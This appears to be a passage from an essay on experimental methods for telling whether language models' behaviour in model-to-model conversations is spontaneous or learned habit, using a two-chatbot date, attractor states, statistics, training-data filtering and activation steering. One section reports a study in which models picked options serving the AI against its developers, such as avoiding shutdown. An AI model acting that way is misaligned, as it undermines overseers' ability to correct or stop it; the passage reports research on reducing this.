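The best rule is to choose at random which runs to show. Showing the most striking run is fine as an illustration if the operator says it was chosen for that reason and reports how often anything similar happened.

Publishing the other transcripts also helps, because readers can suggest explanations for odd behavior. One reader of *models have some pretty funny attractor states* looked through its conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The post gave the system prompt as "You are a helpful assistant", but the copies seemed to know immediately that they were both AIs, so the reader suspected that the experimenter had used a different prompt. In another conversation, one copy claimed to have been a human all along. The reader noticed that this message began with a marker that normally opens a user's turn, so the model may have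 been confused about whose turn it was writing. The experimenter replied that the claim had appeared only once, in a fairly small number of runs.

### A date with the predictions written down first

A proper test could start with a conversation between two copies of a model. They receive the names William and Laura and the instruction "You are on a date. Get to know each other." The software runs the conversation for 40 turns and repeats it 100 times, at an ordinary temperature so that the runs aren't nearly identical.

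Before the first run, both sides write down what they expect. This is hard for the pattern side, because pattern completion in the broad sense is compatible with any result. They have to commit to a specific prediction, such as that anyone who knows the prompt, the opening and the model's habits can predict what kind of conversation will follow. The spontaneity side has to say which of the five criteria William will meet, and what result would show that he doesn't. Summerfield and colleagues recommend registering plans in advance and adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together.

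Writing predictions down also guards against lucky results. Six independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have about a 26% chance of producing at least one.

The two sides also need definitions that a stranger could apply. For example, an exchange might count as a quarrel only if each speaker rejects the other's position at least twice. Scorers shouldn't know which version of the experiment each transcript came from.

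The researchers then change one thing at a time:

| Change | Prediction if the model follows habits and cues | Prediction if it acts spontaneously | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, just 100 reruns | Nearly all runs take one of a few usual courses | Some runs leave those courses for a reason found in the conversation | Departure |
| System prompt: ask for a garden plan and don't mention a date | Talk of love disappears | Talk of love keeps returning at the garden's expense | Ownership |
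| Opening line: ask an unrelated question | The opening decides whether love comes up | One of them raises love anyway | Initiation |
| Topic: ask how love resembles the drainage of a car park | Stock images of love, with drains added | Apt ideas that don't turn up in the training text | Originality |
| Partner: let a different model play Laura | William gives his usual speech or copies her manner | William answers this Laura's objections | Responsiveness |
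| Say that the partner is human | The label alone changes how warm William is | His warmth depends on what she says | Responsiveness |
| Use the base model | The behaviour is missing or much rarer | No clear prediction | Departure |

Telling William that Laura is human is a weak test, because a person would also have good reasons to speak differently to a human and a machine. Changing the opening line is only slightly better, since a model could have a habit of raising love whatever anyone says first. Changing the partner works best if the earlier conversation stays the same, as it did when an experimenter let Kimi K2 continue a conversation between two copies of Claude. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* used a looser version of this test, running separate debates for self-play and mixed-play, and added checks with neutral roles and repeated seeds.

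Both versions of William should start from the same few lines of script, because the base model needs them to take part. In a small informal test, *minimal prompt induction of self talk in base llms*, a base model produced no structured output from an empty or one-token prompt in about 20 tries per condition, but it consistently produced dialogue with roles after a minimal instruction. Without the script, a base William who never mentions love may simply not have recognised that he was on a date. Any difference that remains with the script would show that post-training mattered, but not whether it produced an aim or a habit.

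Some research already uses control prompts in this way. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) compared one experimental prompt with three controls, in 50 trials per model. After the experimental prompt, GPT-4o described an "awareness of focusing purely on the act of focus itself", but in a control condition it denied having any direct subjective experience. Someone could have supported either view by posting only the reply that fit it.

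Changing the system prompt is the most useful test, because the new prompt can include an instruction that conflicts with an aim. The post on funny attractor states describes one attempt. GPT-5.2 tends to turn conversations into frameworks and procedures, so the experimenter gave it a system prompt that banned frameworks, protocols, version numbers and decision trees, and told it to talk like a person. Two copies of the model began by discussing why busy days can feel unsatisfying. By turn 22, one was asking the other to pick two words from a menu so that it could choose a ten-minute task for an imaginary person.

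By this test, GPT-5.2's attachment to procedures looks more like its own than any love between chatbots does. But a stubborn habit would give the same result as an aim. One way to distinguish them is to block the usual way of acting. A man who wants to tell his wife he loves her but has lost his voice will write a note. If researchers banned William from using the word "love" and its synonyms, he might name a rose after Laura in the garden plan if he had an aim, whereas with only a habit he would probably just declare his love less often or break the ban. When the experimenter kept the bans and asked GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing, it stuck to climbing in three runs but analysed falls with the same step-by-step precision, which seems more like a manner than a goal.

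### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model responds to repetition. They prepare 100 conversations that have become repetitive and 100 varied ones of the same length, and have the model continue each one. It changes the subject in 30 of the repetitive conversations and 6 of the varied ones.

The question is whether chance could easily produce a gap of 24 percentage points. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates and n₁ and n₂ as the numbers of conversations, one divides the gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if researchers repeated the experiment:

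z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

z = (0.30 − 0.06) / √[(0.30 × 0.70)/100 + (0.06 × 0.94)/100] = 0.24 / 0.0516 ≈ 4.65

If repetition had no effect, a z-score beyond ±2 would occur about once in 20 experiments, and one beyond ±4 less than once in 10,000. So the model almost certainly responds to repetition, or to something that accompanies it.

Now suppose the model had also broken off 28 of the varied conversations. The gap would be 2 points, the standard error 0.0642 and z about 0.3. There would be no sign that repetition mattered, and the model might just change the subject every so often. (The result wouldn't rule out a modest effect. A gap of up to about 15 points would still be compatible with it.)

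The calculation assumes that the 100 conversations in each group are independent. If the researchers wrote only five repetitive conversations and five varied ones, and continued each 20 times, continuations of the same conversation would tend to resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be about 2.6 times as large and the first z would fall from 4.65 to 1.8. Most of the apparent evidence would have come from counting the same few conversations repeatedly.

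Even with 100 separate conversations, the first result could be a learned reaction to repetition. People say "we're going round in circles" in novels, meetings and forum threads, and a model may have learned to do the same. The experiment is therefore evidence of responsiveness, but it doesn't test originality or ownership. It also doesn't show that the model departed from its usual behavior, which may be to break off 30% of repetitive conversations.

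To test whether the model is reacting to repetition itself or to the reason for it, the researchers could also tell it that the two speakers are rehearsing the chorus of a song, so they want to repeat themselves. If the model still broke off 30 times in 100, it would be reacting to repeated words whether or not they were a problem. If the rate fell to 5 in 100, it would be taking the reason for the repetition into account. It could have learned to do that too, but this would be closer to judgement than to a reflex.

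The researchers would also have to decide how long a break must last. In one conversation in the attractor post, Claude Sonnet and Grok invented a colour called "synchroil". Sonnet then announced that it had to "break phase-lock with radical honesty" because they were repeating themselves. Grok agreed, but they ended up sending each other identical lines about synchroil resting. A judge who only looked for announcements would count this as a break, while one who required five turns on a new subject would not.

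### Removing text from the training data

To find out whether a model would have talked about love without having read about machines in love, researchers would have to train it without that text, because behaviour alone can't show this.

People have suggested similar tests for consciousness. According to *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026), OpenAI head Sam Altman raised the idea in 2023 of training a model on data that never mentions consciousness, to see whether something like consciousness still emerges. He attributed the idea to Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders. The paper suggests trying this with WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia. But Wikipedia has a long article on consciousness, so WikiBERT wouldn't really meet Altman's condition.

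In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed text from the training data and trained a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, though they were studying misbehaviour rather than love. They wanted to know whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much about AI behaving badly. Using a blocklist, the researchers found general discussion of AI and stories about sinister non-human minds, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and replaced them with other documents from the same collection to keep the total amount of text the same.

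They then gave both models scenarios with two options, one of which served the AI against its developers' interests, for example by avoiding shutdown. The model trained on everything chose that option 45% of the time on one set of questions and 40% on a second, compared with 31% and 22% for the filtered model. Removing the text therefore changed the model's choices on questions that didn't require it to repeat that text.

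The remaining 31% didn't necessarily come from the model itself, because guessing could also produce it. With only two options, a model that chose at random would pick the bad one half the time, so a model that guessed on 62% of the questions and chose well on the rest would also score 31%. The error bars reflect eight wordings of each question, not repeated training, so they don't show how much two models trained on the same text would differ by chance.

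Adding text had a larger effect. When about 1% of the training text consisted of artificial documents about AIs behaving well in difficult situations, the model chose badly 9% of the time on the first set and 6% on the second. After post-training to turn it into an assistant, and with a system prompt that asked for good behaviour, this model still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the unfiltered text alone. Text about AIs early in training can therefore still influence how a model acts after post-training.

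To test the William and Laura case, researchers could train a model without any story, review or forum thread in which a machine loves somebody. They couldn't remove all writing about love, because the model needs the vocabulary. They should also train a second model with the same amount of unrelated text removed, in case removing any text changes behaviour. If only the first model stopped declaring love, its declarations had depended on writing about machines in love. If both models kept declaring love, the first must have extended what it learned about human love to an AI speaker. That would be some evidence of originality, though the extension is fairly obvious for a model playing a character called William.

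The main obstacle is the computing time required. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, and their model was much smaller than the ones people usually set up on dates.

### Changing something inside the model

Researchers can also keep the text the same and change the model's activations, as Anthropic did with its emotion vectors. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied models that break off mid-answer and start again, a behaviour close to the one in the worked example.

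Researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to do ordinary things while they artificially boosted an unrelated concept inside the model. In one case, the question was about calculating probability and the concept was body positions. The model began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible answer, although the boost was still on. Llama restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and just over half of those restarts improved the answer. Without a boost, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials across the five models tested.

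McKenzie and colleagues then looked for internal features that respond differently depending on whether an answer matches its question. They found 26, and setting them all to zero reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%. With nearly 4,900 trials in each condition, the formula above gives a z of about 3.8, though this is probably somewhat too high because the trials shared 38 questions. Setting random features to zero didn't reduce the rate. So these 26 features help cause the restarts, but the model still restarted about three quarters as often without them.

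In another control, researchers gave an unboosted model an answer that had already gone off topic, and it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time. The model therefore seems to notice the mistake largely by reading the text already written. It is harder to explain in the same way how the model stayed on topic afterwards. Under the same boost, beginning an answer with the model's own text from after a restart improved it about twice as much, compared with no lead-in, as beginning it with an equally long piece of on-topic text.

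They also trained a smaller model on artificial examples of self-correction. It restarted more often, but its restarts were no more successful. This result is useful for the wider dispute because it separates learning to say "wait, that's not right" from being able to correct the mistake. A model could similarly learn to say "we're repeating ourselves" without getting better at finding something new to discuss.

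In the love experiment, researchers could look for features that become active before the model breaks off a repetitive exchange, switch them off, and see whether there are fewer than 30 breaks in 100. The rest of its conversation would have to stay normal, because the experiment would fail if William stopped changing the subject because he could no longer form a sentence. In *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026), adding an "introspection" direction to a model's activations increased its introspective vocabulary, but subtracting it only made the text less coherent.

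Changing an activation may also push the model towards certain words without changing the information it reasons from. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a way to check. The researchers trained models to keep a running record of a system with known rules, then altered the internal representation of one recorded state without changing the written record. The models applied the next rule to the altered state, and their answers changed correctly when the rule changed. Researchers could similarly alter William's representation of Laura's opinion so that she agreed with him. He should then stop rebutting her and perhaps ask when she changed her mind. If he only became more affectionate, the change probably affected his tone and not what he was responding to.

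### What if everything a model does is learned?

*The Epistemic Asymmetry of Consciousness Self-Reports* (2025) includes a dialogue in which a user tells Claude 3.5 Sonnet that models' talk of feelings is "merely learned textual patterns" and asks for help finding evidence of this. Claude replies that this makes it somewhat sad, then adds that even this thought could be mechanical text prediction. It is hard to imagine a reply that would have changed the user's mind, because the model would have learned that reply too.

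Someone could object to every experiment above that William learned his behavior, whether he breaks off a repetitive conversation or carries on. This is correct as far as it goes, since training shaped every weight in the model. But if "spontaneous" means "without a learned cause", then by definition no model is spontaneous, and the results don't matter, whether there were 6 breaks in the varied conversations or 28. That definition would also exclude the man who proposed in the supermarket queue, because he learned to propose from films.

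Even if everything a model does is learned, whether it meets the five criteria is still an open question. Training may have caused William to mention monogamy, but that doesn't settle whether he or Laura mentioned it first, or whether his rebuttal depended on her objection. Lindsey similarly points out that a model may really introspect some of the time even if it learned how to sound introspective from its training text.

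People who think language models can act spontaneously can make their own view untestable just as easily. If William drops the subject of monogamy as soon as someone asks him for a garden plan, they could say that he chose to be polite.

A more reasonable objection is that we should prefer the simpler explanation when both fit the results. That seems right, provided that its proponents made their predictions in advance. Proponents of pattern completion could give a forecaster the prompt, the first ten messages and a record of the model's habits, and ask what William will do next. Accurate forecasts would count against departure but not against responsiveness, since the man who said "I love you" when his wife laughed was predictable too.
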